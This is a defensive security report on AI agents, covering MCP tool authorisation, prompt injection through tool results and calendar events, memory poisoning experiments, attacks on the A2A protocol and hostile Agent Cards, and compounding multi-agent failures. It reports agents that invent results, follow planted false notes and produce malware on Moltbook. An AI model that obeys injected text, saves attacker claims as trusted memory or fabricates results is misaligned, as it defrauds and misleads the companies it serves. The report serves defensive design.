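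ASD's ACSC and its partners add that isolated agents should have no write access to logs, so that a compromised agent cannot erase evidence of its actions.

### How MCP connects an agent to its tools

Many agents now reach their tools through MCP. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits, four times the figure at the start of the year. MCP is clearly growing, but the number is a poor guide to how many people use it because automated builds account for some of the downloads.

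MCP has three roles. The host is the application that contains the model. A server is a program that offers tools, such as those for the accounting system. A client is the part of the host that connects to one server. The server sends the client its tool descriptions, which the host passes to the model. When the model requests a tool, the client forwards the request and the server carries it out.

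The current version of the specification dates from 28 July 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), it removes sessions, so a server no longer tracks a conversation by its connection. To keep information between calls, a server issues a handle, a reference that the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. A manipulated model could send somebody else's handle, so the server should check that each handle belongs to the caller.

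### What the specification requires for authorisation

Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under the protocol's *Authorization* (2026), servers that communicate over the web "should" follow a procedure that builds on a draft of OAuth 2.1. Local servers, which run on the same machine as the host, should take their credentials from the machine's environment. These credentials can be long-lived secrets within reach of any program the user runs, so a company should review local servers first.

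A web server that supports authorisation refuses the agent's first call and points it to an authorisation server. The refusal should also name the permissions the call needs. The client then requests a token specifically for that web server, which must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass the client's token on to other systems. These rules limit the damage one bad server can do.

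According to the security rules that Model Context Protocol (2026) publishes with the specification, binding a token to one server works only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". Clients must always name the intended server, but an older authorisation server may ignore the name. The manufacturer can test for this by checking whether its payment server refuses a contract token.

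Limits on how many permissions a client can request are looser. Clients should request only what they need, but if a server doesn't specify the permissions for a call, the client asks for everything on the server's published list. That list is meant to be minimal, but a careless developer can put every permission on it.

An agent's permissions also tend to grow. When a call needs more than the current token allows, the client should request a new token that combines the old and new permissions, so that it doesn't lose access it needs elsewhere. But ASD's ACSC and its partners want elevated rights revoked as soon as a sub-task is finished. A company can partly satisfy both by putting payments on a separate MCP server, where the permissions the agent collects for contracts and email won't work.

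The specification leaves the workings of the authorisation server to its developer, so how long tokens last and how quickly they can be revoked depend on a product that the manufacturer has to examine separately and that may belong to another company. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that authorisation in a typical deployment may span several systems and organisations.

Before the July revision, the US National Security Agency published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a critical review that describes gaps developers and operators must close before they can use MCP confidently in security-critical settings. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, these gaps include weak access controls, poor approval workflows and limited audit logging. The July revision tightened authorisation, but someone can still wrongly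 approve a correctly authorised call or fail to log it.

The NSA also argues that agent systems, especially those that use MCP, pose systemic risks that established defences do not adequately address. Its view of those defences sounds less confident than the joint guidance, but it still considers authentication and input validation necessary.

### How a tool can mislead the agent

An agent chooses a tool by reading a description written by the tool's developer. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents more often pick tools with persuasive descriptions, which a vendor could exploit to win business or an attacker to receive data. The agencies also describe "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a tool under the same name as a legitimate one, or a similar name. An agent that looks for tools by itself could miss a one-letter difference.

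The data a tool returns can also mislead an agent, even when the tool itself is trustworthy. On its official blog, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project described a demonstration in which researchers placed instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. The agent read the event through a calendar tool and could act on the instructions through another tool that runs code on the user's machine. Neither tool was malicious, but the project's maintainers blame the code tool most, because a single injected instruction could make an agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data.

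MCP lets a server label its tools, for instance as read-only or destructive. A client might then skip the confirmation step for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. But a dishonest server can label a tool read-only and delete files with it, so clients must treat the labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. By default, a tool without labels counts as potentially destructive. In March 2026, many servers still supplied no labels, and clients differed in how strictly they applied this default.

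Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), asked during the original review how a client could use information that it can't trust. The best answer is probably that labels are useful between parties who already trust each other. For example, a company that runs its own servers can base rules on their labels. For tools from strangers, the MCP maintainers recommend network controls or isolation wherever someone needs a guarantee.

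### Vetting tools before the agent sees them

The simplest defence against look-alike tools is to stop the agent from searching for tools. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a trusted registry of third-party components and a list of approved tools and versions that the organisation regularly checks. Someone at the manufacturer would confirm who publishes a tool, obtain it from that publisher, test it, and add that exact version to the list.

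Pinning a tool's version protects users if a later release is harmful. Cline's altered release was available for about eight hours, so a company that waited a day before installing new versions would not have installed it. But waiting also delays security fixes, and the agencies want components to be up to date as well as approved. A short delay for ordinary releases and a quick review for urgent fixes is a sensible compromise.

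A company can't fix the version of a tool that runs on somebody else's server, because the operator can change it at any time. But the company can save the tool names, descriptions and inputs it approved, compare them with what the server sends each time, and block the tool if anything differs. The July revision of MCP makes this easier, since a server's tool list no longer varies from one connection to the next. The comparison won't detect a change in what the tool does if its description stays the same, so the limits on data and network access are still necessary.

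The agencies also refer buyers to CISA's advice on the software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a product. If researchers find a flaw in a common component, the manufacturer can search these lists to see which of its tools contain it. The list doesn't show that a component is safe, and it can go out of date quickly when a tool loads new packages while it runs. A buyer should ask the vendor to switch that behaviour off or to name every package the tool may load.

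The agencies also recommend writing tool descriptions in one consistent format, without persuasive language. For example, "the best and most reliable way to pay any supplier" becomes "creates a draft payment to a registered supplier". Where the software allows, the manufacturer should replace publishers' descriptions with its own, which also removes any instructions hidden in the originals.

### Three approaches to limiting tools

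The joint guidance is the most useful current document as a checklist because it covers approved versions, tool logs, checks on what tools return and restrictions on what tools can do. It doesn't specify a policy format, so two vendors can both follow it and still write rules that don't work in each other's products.

The Singapore addendum has separate controls for limiting an agent's agency and for external tools. This is sensible because a tool can pass one set of controls and fail the other. A payment tool from a reputable bank may pass every supply-chain check and still give the agent far more power than it needs. A currency converter with no permissions may look harmless but come from a criminal and return hostile text.

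The third document, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, covers where to enforce the rules. It defines how agent platforms expose "middleware hooks", points in the software where outside code can inspect an action and intervene, and how to enforce safety policies through them. The policies are declarative, meaning they state what must be true of an action and leave the checking to the platform. OWASP intends them to be portable, so a company that changes its agent platform should be able to keep its rules.

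The standard would let the manufacturer move its payment policy to a new vendor without rewriting it. It provides a way to enforce a £1,000 limit, but someone still has to decide on the limit, and the vendor has to build the hooks.

A hook in the agent platform can check only what passes through the platform in a form it can interpret. If an agent runs a script that contacts a payment system directly with a stray token, the hook may receive only the command to run the script, with no indication of a payment. The company should therefore repeat its most important rules in the system that holds the money. Railway's delay on API deletions works this way, because it applies to every caller.

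These documents are most useful together. The manufacturer can take its requirements from the joint guidance, use its Singapore-style workflow map to decide which calls need a policy, and ask vendors whether they support the Agent Control Standard. If a vendor doesn't, a gateway in front of the accounting system can enforce most of the same controls on payments.

### Keeping untrusted text away from private data

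Tools that are safe on their own can be dangerous in combination. The software developer Simon Willison calls one such combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker who controls one piece of text that the agent reads can then get it to read private data and send it out. An agent that reads untrusted content should therefore lack at least one of the other two capabilities.

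The procurement agent has all three, since it reads contract prices and supplier email and can send email. The manufacturer could divide the work so that the part that reads incoming email can't see contracts or send anything. Or it could let the agent send only fixed order forms to registered addresses, with no free text where a price could be hidden.

The Model Context Protocol maintainers point out that this risk depends on the combination of tools in a session, because users routinely combine tools from several servers. An email search tool may be safe until somebody adds a tool that posts to the web. One proposed remedy is to trace taint across the whole session and block, or require approval for, any action that could send data out.

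Willison's rule is about data theft, but fraud can require fewer conditions. The false invoice required only untrusted content and a payment tool. If an agent can spend money or delete records, the company should likewise keep outside text separate from those actions.

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested a thorough version of this separation, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from emails and other outside text. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks tool calls against a policy.

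On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The security is provable because it follows from how the software runs the program and doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. Text in an email can't add a step to the program, and the software won't send a value anywhere the policy forbids. CaMeL completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks than the undefended agent, which seems acceptable for an agent that makes payments, though perhaps not for one that sorts a mailbox.

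CaMeL's guarantee depends on the policy it enforces. The false invoice contained no instructions, so separating the models would not have stopped it, and the second model would have extracted the criminal's account number. CaMeL would have helped only if its policy prohibited payments to account numbers taken from emails. The design also handles open-ended requests poorly. If a buyer asks the agent to "do whatever the supplier needs", the first model can't write the program, because the steps depend on the contents of an email it doesn't see.

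*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the same idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and found a further weakness. Such an agent has to plan for what it might see, so its program contains branches, such as what to do if a warning box appears. The separation kept injected instructions out of the plan, but an attacker who altered the screen could still steer the agent down a branch that the plan allowed. The protected agents also retained, at best, a little over half the performance of frontier models without the design. For now, a company that wants this kind of guarantee should give its agent narrow tools instead of access to the screen.

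## Protecting an agent's memory

Keeping a supplier's text away from the payment tool during one task achieves little if the agent saves that text and reads it again next month. To prevent this problem, known as memory poisoning, a company first has to know what its agent stores in memory and how each item gets there.

### What an agent keeps

A session's context is everything the model processes during one task, such as instructions, emails and tool results. It has no effect after the session ends unless something copies part of it into longer-term storage.

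Saved notes and preferences persist. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides them into facts, records of past tasks, and procedures. One example of a fact is that a helmet supplier ships in cartons of twenty. A procedure is a set of steps the agent follows whenever a similar task comes up, so a poisoned procedure can do more harm than a poisoned fact.

Many agents also have a searchable document store, which holds longer material such as contracts and manuals. The scaffolding finds passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. Employees usually choose the documents, but people outside the company may have written some of the text, such as a supplier who drafted a contract clause.

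Several agents or users may also share a memory, sometimes unintentionally. For example, a cache of recent tool results becomes shared memory if one user's session can use results from another's.

Dash and colleagues identify four ways that content enters long-term memory: the agent follows an instruction in a piece of text to remember something; it follows a standing instruction to save whatever seems important; software summarises a session when it ends or grows too long for the model; or the agent turns a finished task into a procedure. Controlling only the "save note" tool therefore addresses only part of the problem, because a supplier's false statement can also end up in a summary.

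### How a false note outlasts the attack

An ordinary prompt injection works only while the hostile text is in the model's input, but a single successful write to memory can affect an agent long afterwards. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely states that a user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while an agent that saves the statement as a preference might leak every later invoice, even after the company has deleted the email and blocked the sender.

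The delay also makes the cause harder to find. An investigator who looks at the session with the bad payment sees the agent following its own notes, and the email that produced them may be weeks old.

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code found by researchers at Cisco, where the post's author works. A developer copied a code repository, let the agent help and approved the installation of some missing packages. Hostile content then reached the agent's memory and global settings, so it could influence work on other projects, even after a restart. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model treats as highly trusted. This blocked the attack Cisco had found, but other agents may still treat saved notes as highly trusted.

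If users share a memory store, one user's session can also affect another's. There is less evidence on this. Dash and colleagues excluded shared stores from their study, so their success rates don't measure how often it would happen.

### What the experiments measured

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested six models as assistants with memory. The attacker could alter only a document that the user gave the assistant, and could not access the memory or later sessions. The researchers used an automated search to find wording that worked across many documents.

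When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved the attacker's false preference or belief in 99.8% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 64%, but it saved false notes about actions, such as running code or handling files, in only 6.5%. Part of the difference between the models came from the surrounding software, since GPT-5.5 saved fewer false notes when the researchers gave it a memory set-up modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

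A saved note does no harm until the agent retrieves it and acts on it. In simulated agent tasks related to the false note, a separate memory manager retrieved it at least 94% of the time, and the models then acted on it in 60% to 89% of tests. The full attack, from document to harmful action, succeeded 3% to 66% of the time, depending on the model. These figures are a better guide to risk than the 99.8%, though newer models may behave differently. The researchers also found that an agent can follow a false note while appearing to do what the user asked.

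Yang and colleagues tested different memory systems with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The attacker only added text to one tool result in the first session. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session, first for simple hostile text and then for text tuned to the memory system.

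| Memory system | What it mainly stores | Simple text | Tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | Linked facts and past episodes | 39% | 67% |
| Graphiti | A graph of relations | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | Several levels of memory, including a core that is always present | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | Facts extracted by a model | 15% | 40% |

Four of the five systems almost always stored the simple text in some form, so most of the variation arose after storage. A-MEM retrieved the hostile content in 90% of later tasks. Graphiti did so in 33%, partly because it returns short facts about relations instead of whole episodes.

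The table is a poor basis for choosing a product. In a further test, which mixed different kinds of task and started with about fifty ordinary conversations already in memory, Letta's rate fell to zero, while Memora's was still 45%. A company would have to test a memory system on a workload similar to its own.

The attack also had little effect on the agent's success at its assigned tasks, although recall of ordinary conversations got worse in three of the five systems. Someone who checks only whether tasks are completed would probably not notice the attack. Testing only the first session would also miss much of the problem. With A-MEM, the tuned text worked immediately in 19% of runs but affected 44% of later tasks.

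Dash and colleagues planted false memories in two working agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, through content the agents read. The attacks succeeded about half the time on average, and more often against agents that read and wrote memory more freely. This is a problem for vendors, who usually promote their agents' ability to remember more.

### Deciding what may enter memory

The strongest control is to deny the agent permission to write to its memory. The part of the procurement agent that reads supplier email could have no access to memory, while a separate program saves a few fixed fields, such as carton size and usual delivery day. The same restriction has to cover automatic summaries and new procedures. The agent learns less as a result. If a supplier mentions in an email that its warehouse closes in August, somebody has to enter that by hand, or the agent will place an order in August.

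Telling the model not to save outside claims is easier but much weaker. When Pulipaka and colleagues added a plain instruction to this effect, GPT-5.5 still saved the false preferences in about 95% of trials. A more carefully optimised instruction reduced this to 1%, but the rate rose to 15% after the attacker adapted. With Kimi-K2.6, the same adaptation raised the rate from 6% to 65%. Neither instruction stopped the models from saving things when users asked them to, so a company loses little by adding one, but it shouldn't treat the instruction as a permission control.

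Each note also needs a record of its source, its date, and how far the company trusts that source. Dash and colleagues found no robust way of tracking this in current systems. Software has to fill in the record, because the model can't reliably tell which text a fact came from. A cautious rule, based on taint tracing, is to give each note the trust level of the least trusted text in the session. Under that rule, one supplier email makes every note from the session untrusted, including those based on what the manager said, though smaller sessions reduce this problem.

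Source records also create a privacy risk, because a log of who told the agent what, and when, can reveal a good deal about employees and suppliers. The manufacturer could store a reference to the email instead of a copy, and limit who can look it up.

Software can then check a note before storing it. Pulipaka and colleagues had a separate model scan documents for hidden attempts to write to memory, and the best scanner located them very accurately. *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) describes an open-source program that sits between an agent and its memory and screens every read and write. The program also compares cryptographic hashes to detect changes to the memory that bypass this screening. Such checks add delay and will sometimes reject a genuine note. Where a separate program writes memories after the session, the check has to come between that program and the store, because the assistant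 has already finished with the document by then.

Scanners work best against text that looks like an attack. Dash and colleagues distinguish such text from false information with no suspicious wording, which an agent saves because it seems relevant. For example, "We have moved our account to another bank" looks normal even if it is false. For important facts, the software should compare the claim with a record that the agent can't edit, or ask an employee to confirm it. Asking about every note would bring back the approval fatigue seen with coding agents, so the manufacturer should require confirmation only for notes that could affect money or access.

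### Separating, expiring and rereading notes

Giving each user a separate memory limits how many people one false note can affect, but each user then has to teach the agent the same preference. A company can add a shared area for facts that an employee has checked, and make it read-only for the agent.

Separating an agent's memory by task probably prevents less harm than it seems to. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the memory manager retrieved false notes in at least 94% of related agent tasks and at most 18% of unrelated ones. A false note about the helmet supplier mainly affects helmet orders, and the agent would still be allowed to read the note when handling those orders.

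Expiry limits how long a bad note can last. Notes based on an outsider's claim should expire soonest, and those that an employee has confirmed can stay longer. Companies shouldn't rely on old notes losing influence by themselves. Yang and colleagues found that the hostile text lost influence over time in four of the memory systems, but with Letta it still affected about 15% of tasks more than thirty sessions later. Expiry also removes personal data that the company no longer needs. However, it deletes accurate notes too, and an employee who has to tell the agent the carton size every week will soon stop using it.

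When the agent reads a note, the scaffolding should present it as information with a source and a date, and keep it out of the standing instructions. ASD's ACSC and its partners want agents to consider how far they can trust a data source when making decisions. This helps, but the model still decides whether to act on the note. In tests by Yang and colleagues, agents with Letta acted on simple hostile text in 24% of the tasks where they retrieved it, and on tuned hostile text in 64%.

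Ordinary software should therefore enforce the most important limits. For example, the payment tool could refuse any value that came from an untrusted note. Such checks slow the agent down, and a strict rule will sometimes block a correct note. An agent that treats all its notes as untrusted will keep asking people for information it has already stored.

No one can yet reliably estimate how much defending an agent's memory reduces its usefulness. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reported in July that no earlier work had both proposed defences against poisoning through tool inputs and measured the resulting loss of usefulness.

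### A false account number in a summary

The manufacturer's rules block the procurement agent from saving new bank details. Suppose the block covers the note-saving tool but not the automatic summary. On day 0, a criminal writes from the helmet supplier's mailbox to say that the supplier has changed banks, and the summary of that session includes the new account number.

Suppose also that the company has not yet installed the payment policy that takes account numbers from its supplier register. The supplier sends a genuine £840 invoice every week from day 3. Each invoice shows the old account number, but the agent treats it as out of date and uses the one in memory. The clerk releases each payment. The supplier may ask for its money on day 23, or not notice for months.

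| Expiry | Does each payment create a new note with the account number? | False payments by day 23 | False payments by day 90 if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | No | 3 (£2,520) | 13 (£10,920) |
| 7 days | No | 1 (£840) | 1 (£840) |
| 7 days | Yes | 3 (£2,520) | 13 (£10,920) |

With 90-day expiry, the supplier's complaint limits the loss long before the note expires. Seven-day expiry reduces the loss to one payment, but only if the agent doesn't renew the false number. In the last row, the agent pays on day 3 and saves a record of the payment. That record lasts until the end of day 10. The next invoice arrives before then and produces another record, so the cycle continues indefinitely.

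Yang and colleagues saw this kind of spread in all five memory systems. With A-MEM and tuned text, 63% of the later tasks that retrieved hostile content got at least some of it from text the system had written after the original entry. A claim should therefore expire based on the date it was first recorded, however often the agent repeats it, which is possible only if each copy records its source.

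On day 23, the company can restore a copy of the memory from before day 0. Later payments will go to the right account, but the £2,520 is still missing and the agent loses 23 days of genuine notes. If the company keeps only the last 14 daily copies, the oldest is from day 9 and already contains the false number. Backups have to go back further than the time it usually takes to discover a fraud. Keeping backups longer also creates a privacy risk, since they may contain personal data that the company has deleted from the live memory.

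With good source records, the company could delete everything derived from the criminal's email and keep the rest. The company should pause the agent while it does this and remove the email from the agent's reach, or the agent may read the email again and save the same number. The payment policy would have prevented the loss in every row.

### How far the guidance goes

OWASP gives this problem the most attention, with a separate entry for memory and context poisoning in its agentic Top 10 and nine guidelines on prevention and mitigation. PointGuard AI, which sells screening for memory writes, summarises effective defence on its page *OWASP ASI06* as checking what enters memory, separating memory by user and customer, scoring the reliability of sources, gradually removing unverified entries, and having a person review high-risk material when an agent recalls it. These measures cover most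 of the stages from writing a memory to reading it. A small company could start by separating memory and setting unverified entries to expire, which may only require a change of settings.

ASD's ACSC and its partners list memory among the components that widen an agent's attack surface, and they recommend monitoring "memory interactions". Several of their general recommendations also apply to memory, such as checking inputs and having agents show where key parts of an answer came from. But their guidance has no section on memory controls and doesn't specify who may write to memory, how long notes should last or when to separate users.

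For recovery, they recommend mechanisms that return a system to "known-good agent behaviours". An engineer could follow this advice by reinstalling last month's software and leaving the memory unchanged, and the agent would keep paying the criminal. The manufacturer should therefore require in its vendor contract that a rollback cover notes, summaries, procedures and document stores as well as code.

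ETSI's baseline standard is less helpful because it doesn't restrict what an agent writes to its own memory. The workflow mapping in the Singapore addendum can at least show which sources feed into that memory.

The hardest problem is recognising a memory that is false but plausible. OWASP's scanner can look for signs of attack, and the six agencies recommend confirming critical information against several sources, but some claims have no second source. Suppose an attacker hijacks the helmet supplier's mailbox and writes that the minimum order is now 500. No register contradicts this, so the agent saves it, and the warehouse receives 440 helmets it didn't need. An order limit would catch this error. But a false note that one supplier is slow to deliver might lead the agent to order from a competitor, and the company might never find out.

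## Securing communication between agents

Another agent can also send the procurement agent a false claim. The finance department's agent, for example, tells the procurement agent whether the budget covers an order, and the procurement agent acts on the answer. The harm a false answer can do depends partly on how the agents are arranged.

### What each arrangement has to trust

In the simplest arrangement, one coordinator splits a job among sub-agents and assembles their results. The sub-agents treat the coordinator's instructions as legitimate, and the coordinator treats their reports as accurate. One company runs all the agents, so it can inspect or stop any of them. But an attacker who takes over the coordinator gains control of the whole job.

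Among peers, such as the procurement and finance agents, no agent is in charge of the whole task. Each has to trust that the other's requests are authorized and that its answers are based on real data. They can also miss a check because each assumes the other has done it. For example, the finance agent may assume that the procurement agent has vetted a supplier, while the procurement agent takes a budget approval as a sign that the finance agent has.

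Agents from different organisations have the least information about each other. A2A is designed for "opaque execution", in which agents work together without seeing each other's reasoning, memory or tools. A helmet supplier has good reason to hide its pricing rules from customers, but a manufacturer buying from it can then judge the supplier's agent only by what that agent sends.

### A helmet order over A2A

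Google released A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, two months later. In August 2026 it moved to a body within the Linux Foundation, and it has the backing of more than 150 organisations, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Under version 1.0.0 of the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an order could go as follows:

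1. The procurement agent fetches the supplier's Agent Card, a file at a standard location on the supplier's website. It could also find the card in a catalogue, or the manufacturer could enter the location by hand.
2. The card gives the name and skills of the supplier's sales agent, the address for requests and the login methods it accepts. The scaffolding adds the descriptive text to the model's input, and the model decides whether this agent suits the job.
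3. The procurement agent gets a credential separately, for example through OAuth, and attaches it to every request. The supplier's server must check it each time.
4. The procurement agent sends a message ordering sixty helmets. The server opens a task with a number and a status. If the sales agent needs a delivery address, it sets the status to "input required" and waits.
5. The sales agent returns an order confirmation for £840 and marks the task as completed.

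The protocol does more to secure the connection than to establish whether the other agent deserves trust.

| Question | What A2A asks for | What the deployer has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders read the traffic? | Production systems must encrypt it | Keeping certificates and software up to date |
| Who is calling? | The server must authenticate every request | What each caller may do |
| Is the remote server genuine? | Clients should check its certificate | Refusing to connect if the check fails |
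| Has anyone altered the card? | Publishers may sign it, and clients should verify a signature | Whether to insist on a signature, and whose keys to trust |
| Is this message a repeat? | Agents may use message numbers to spot duplicates | Rejecting repeats |
| Are the advertised skills real? | Nothing | Vetting the agent and checking its answers |

A company could turn on every optional protection in the table and still have gaps. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used language models to convert the specification into a formal map of 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched it for attacks by a participant that follows every rule. Expert reviewers confirmed 11 of the 16 candidate attacks. The researchers didn't run any agents, so their results don't show how often such attacks happen, and a careful developer could close some of the gaps in a product.

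When a request passes through a chain of agents, the recipient cannot tell who originally made it. Suppose a buyer asks his procurement agent for helmets, the procurement agent asks the supplier's agent, and that agent asks a freight company's agent to book a lorry. Each agent can identify only its direct caller. If the freight agent needs a credential for the manufacturer's delivery account, its request passes back up the chain and appears to the buyer to come from his own procurement agent. If he sends the credential down the chain, a malicious agent in the middle can keep it.

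The A2A Protocol Working Group recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that needs them. If they must pass through other agents, it recommends binding them to the agent that requested them. Lotfi and colleagues reply that this is impossible if the protocol doesn't identify that agent. They want each request to carry a signed record of the person who started it and every agent involved since, which OAuth token exchange could supply.

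A2A groups related tasks under a conversation identifier, and the supplier's agent may remember prices and approvals from earlier tasks in the group. Lotfi and colleagues found another gap here: A2A has no rule about who owns a conversation, so a rival customer who learned the identifier could open a task in it and get answers based on the manufacturer's negotiations. They read A2A's access rules as covering only tasks. The wording, "tasks and other resources", is arguably broader, but the manufacturer should ask the supplier how its product behaves. The researchers reported both gaps to the A2A maintainers and are working with them on fixes.

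### Genuine messages with false contents

Authentication confirms who sent a message, but the sender may still be lying, following instructions that an attacker hid in its input, or wrong. If the supplier's agent misreads its stock system and promises sixty helmets that don't exist, the promise still arrives over an encrypted connection with a valid credential.

A valid signature on an Agent Card shows that nobody has altered the card since the key holder signed it. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), advises deciding separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key. Checking the signature stops "shadowing", in which an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address for requests, if the client already knows the real company's key. The signature can specify where to download the key, so a client that trusts any key it finds there will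 accept the attacker's key.

*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) studies how a card's wording can mislead the agent that reads it. A hostile card may contain direct instructions or inflated claims such as "industry-leading". It may also advertise skills unrelated to the agent's purpose, such as cryptocurrency transactions for a weather assistant. Some cards also include requests to the security checker for a favourable verdict.

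Language models were tested as checkers on two sets of cards. The first set had 660 cards, made by inserting attacks into real cards and adding matched harmless ones. The best checker caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless cards. The second set had 260 artificial cards covering ten kinds of attack, and the nine models tested on it caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of the attacks.

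Even with the 97% result, most warnings could be false alarms if attacks are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 cards were hostile, the best checker would flag nearly all of those 10 but also about 17 harmless ones. Someone would have to review the warnings, which could lead to the approval fatigue seen with coding agents.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also probed 36.1 million internet domains and found only 310 public Agent Cards. Their scan would have missed agents that companies keep private, but it suggests that few organisations offer a public agent yet. While there are so few, the manufacturer can have a person approve each outside agent and block the rest, which is more reliable than letting the model choose from whatever cards it finds.

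### Controls on messages and hand-offs

ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that attackers could alter, replay or spoof messages between agents. They recommend mutual transport layer security, in which both ends of a connection present certificates. An impostor without the right private key can't connect, and nobody on the network can read or change the traffic. They also want a registry that links each agent to its authorised role, and advise refusing any agent or key that isn't in it.

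Mutual authentication provides little evidence for a later dispute, although the agencies recommend it partly for non-repudiation. The two ends encrypt their traffic with shared keys, so either company could have fabricated its record of the conversation. A signature on the order itself is much better evidence, since only someone with the manufacturer's private key could have made it. A2A has a format for signing cards but none for signing orders, so the two companies would have to agree on one.

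A signature doesn't prevent replay, because a copy of a signed order is still correctly signed. If the supplier's agent processes the same order twice, the manufacturer gets 120 helmets and a bill for £1,680. Each signed order should name its recipient and include a unique number and an expiry time. The supplier's software should store the numbers until they expire and reject repeats. This also catches accidental duplicates, such as an order that the procurement agent sends again after a lost connection.

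ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend separating agents by function and applying strict controls where one hands work to another. The manufacturer's finance agent, for example, could return only "yes" or "no", an amount and a budget code, with no free text. The answer can still be wrong, so the payment software should check the remaining budget in the ledger before it accepts a draft.

The same caution applies to outside agents. The procurement agent can use the supplier's message to learn that a delivery will be late, but it should still take prices and bank details from the company's own records. It should also keep the untrusted label on anything it passes on from the message.

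The number of hand-offs between agents also needs a limit. In a scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, a small flaw makes agents keep replanning and passing vague subtasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, whose instructions compromise a second agent, and false information spreads from there. Lotfi and colleagues found that A2A doesn't prevent agents from delegating in a circle or waiting for each other forever.

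As well as limiting the length of the chain, the manufacturer should cap the total number of agents, messages and minutes that a request may use, and enforce these caps in software outside the model. Even with a five-step limit, one request can start 363 agents if each agent can pass work to three others. In *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) says agents should need live approval from a person before they create more agents than the user authorised in advance. He was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a research and policy organisation concerned with large-scale risks from AI.

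### How errors add up

Small error rates compound along a chain. Suppose a task passes through five hand-offs, each with an independent 2% chance of introducing an error that nobody detects. The chance that all five avoid such an error is 0.98^5, or about 90.4%, so about 9.6% of tasks are affected. With ten hand-offs, the figure is about 18.3%.

If a check after each hand-off caught half the errors, the error rate at each step would fall to 1% and about 4.9% of tasks would be affected. A checker running on the same model as the agents would make many of the same errors, so the share of affected tasks would stay closer to 9.6%.

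Sharing a model can also concentrate errors in time. If all five agents run on one model and fail on the same 2% of tasks, fewer tasks are affected than if their errors were independent. But if the cause is a faulty model update that spoils every task on one day in fifty, all 1,000 tasks would fail that day and none on the other 49, even though the long-run average is still 2%. With independent errors, a day with even 130 affected tasks would be very unusual.

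A company can usually absorb a few bad orders each day, but a day when every order is wrong could stop its production. If its suppliers and customers use the same model, they may fail on the same day. Mallah argues that the total risk in a large deployment may be "orders of magnitude larger" than the risk from one agent. He gives no figures, but he usefully compares the problem to banking, where regulators test how institutions would cope if they all got into difficulty at once. The manufacturer could run a small version of that test by cutting off access to its model provider for an afternoon and checking whether staff can still place orders.

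### Certifying the parts or the whole

Mallah's main objection to component certification is that agents that each comply with the rules can still cause harm when they interact. Suppose the procurement agent orders extra helmets whenever a supplier reports low stock, and the supplier's agent reports low stock whenever orders rise. Each agent behaves as its owner intended and would pass its own tests, but together they could overstock the warehouse. Someone monitoring only one of them would see nothing wrong.

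Mallah's real-world example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. He reports that agents there behaved in ways none of their designers intended, including starting a new "religion", hiring people outside normal channels, and producing new malware. He says nobody was in a position to stop it once it had started. The case shows that large numbers of agents already interact in public. It is weaker evidence that they coordinate spontaneously, because each agent has a user who can tell it what to post. Without seeing those instructions, an observer can't tell how much of the "religion" came from the agents.

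One reply is that a company doesn't need to predict such behaviour if it tests the whole system and limits what the system can do. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend attacking several agents together in simulations, deliberately causing failures, and isolating high-risk agents in separate domains. A monthly limit on helmet spending would end the buying spiral even if no one had foreseen it. Mallah recommends many of the same measures, including segmented networks, rate limits and fixed controls outside the model. The two sides disagree more about how much assurance these measures give than about which ones to build.

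For agents inside one company, the reply is mostly convincing, because the company can list its agents, test them together and cap their combined spending. It is less convincing when the group of agents keeps changing. Twenty agents form 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each new partner or model version adds untested combinations. Limits also work only on measurable harms. A spending cap wouldn't stop two companies' pricing agents from learning to keep prices high without an agreement, a risk Mallah lists. He says there is no validated method for detecting unplanned coordination between agents.

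Certificates for individual agents are still useful, since an agent that fails when tested alone is unlikely to be safe in a group. But buyers should read each one as covering only that agent in the set-up the assessor tested.

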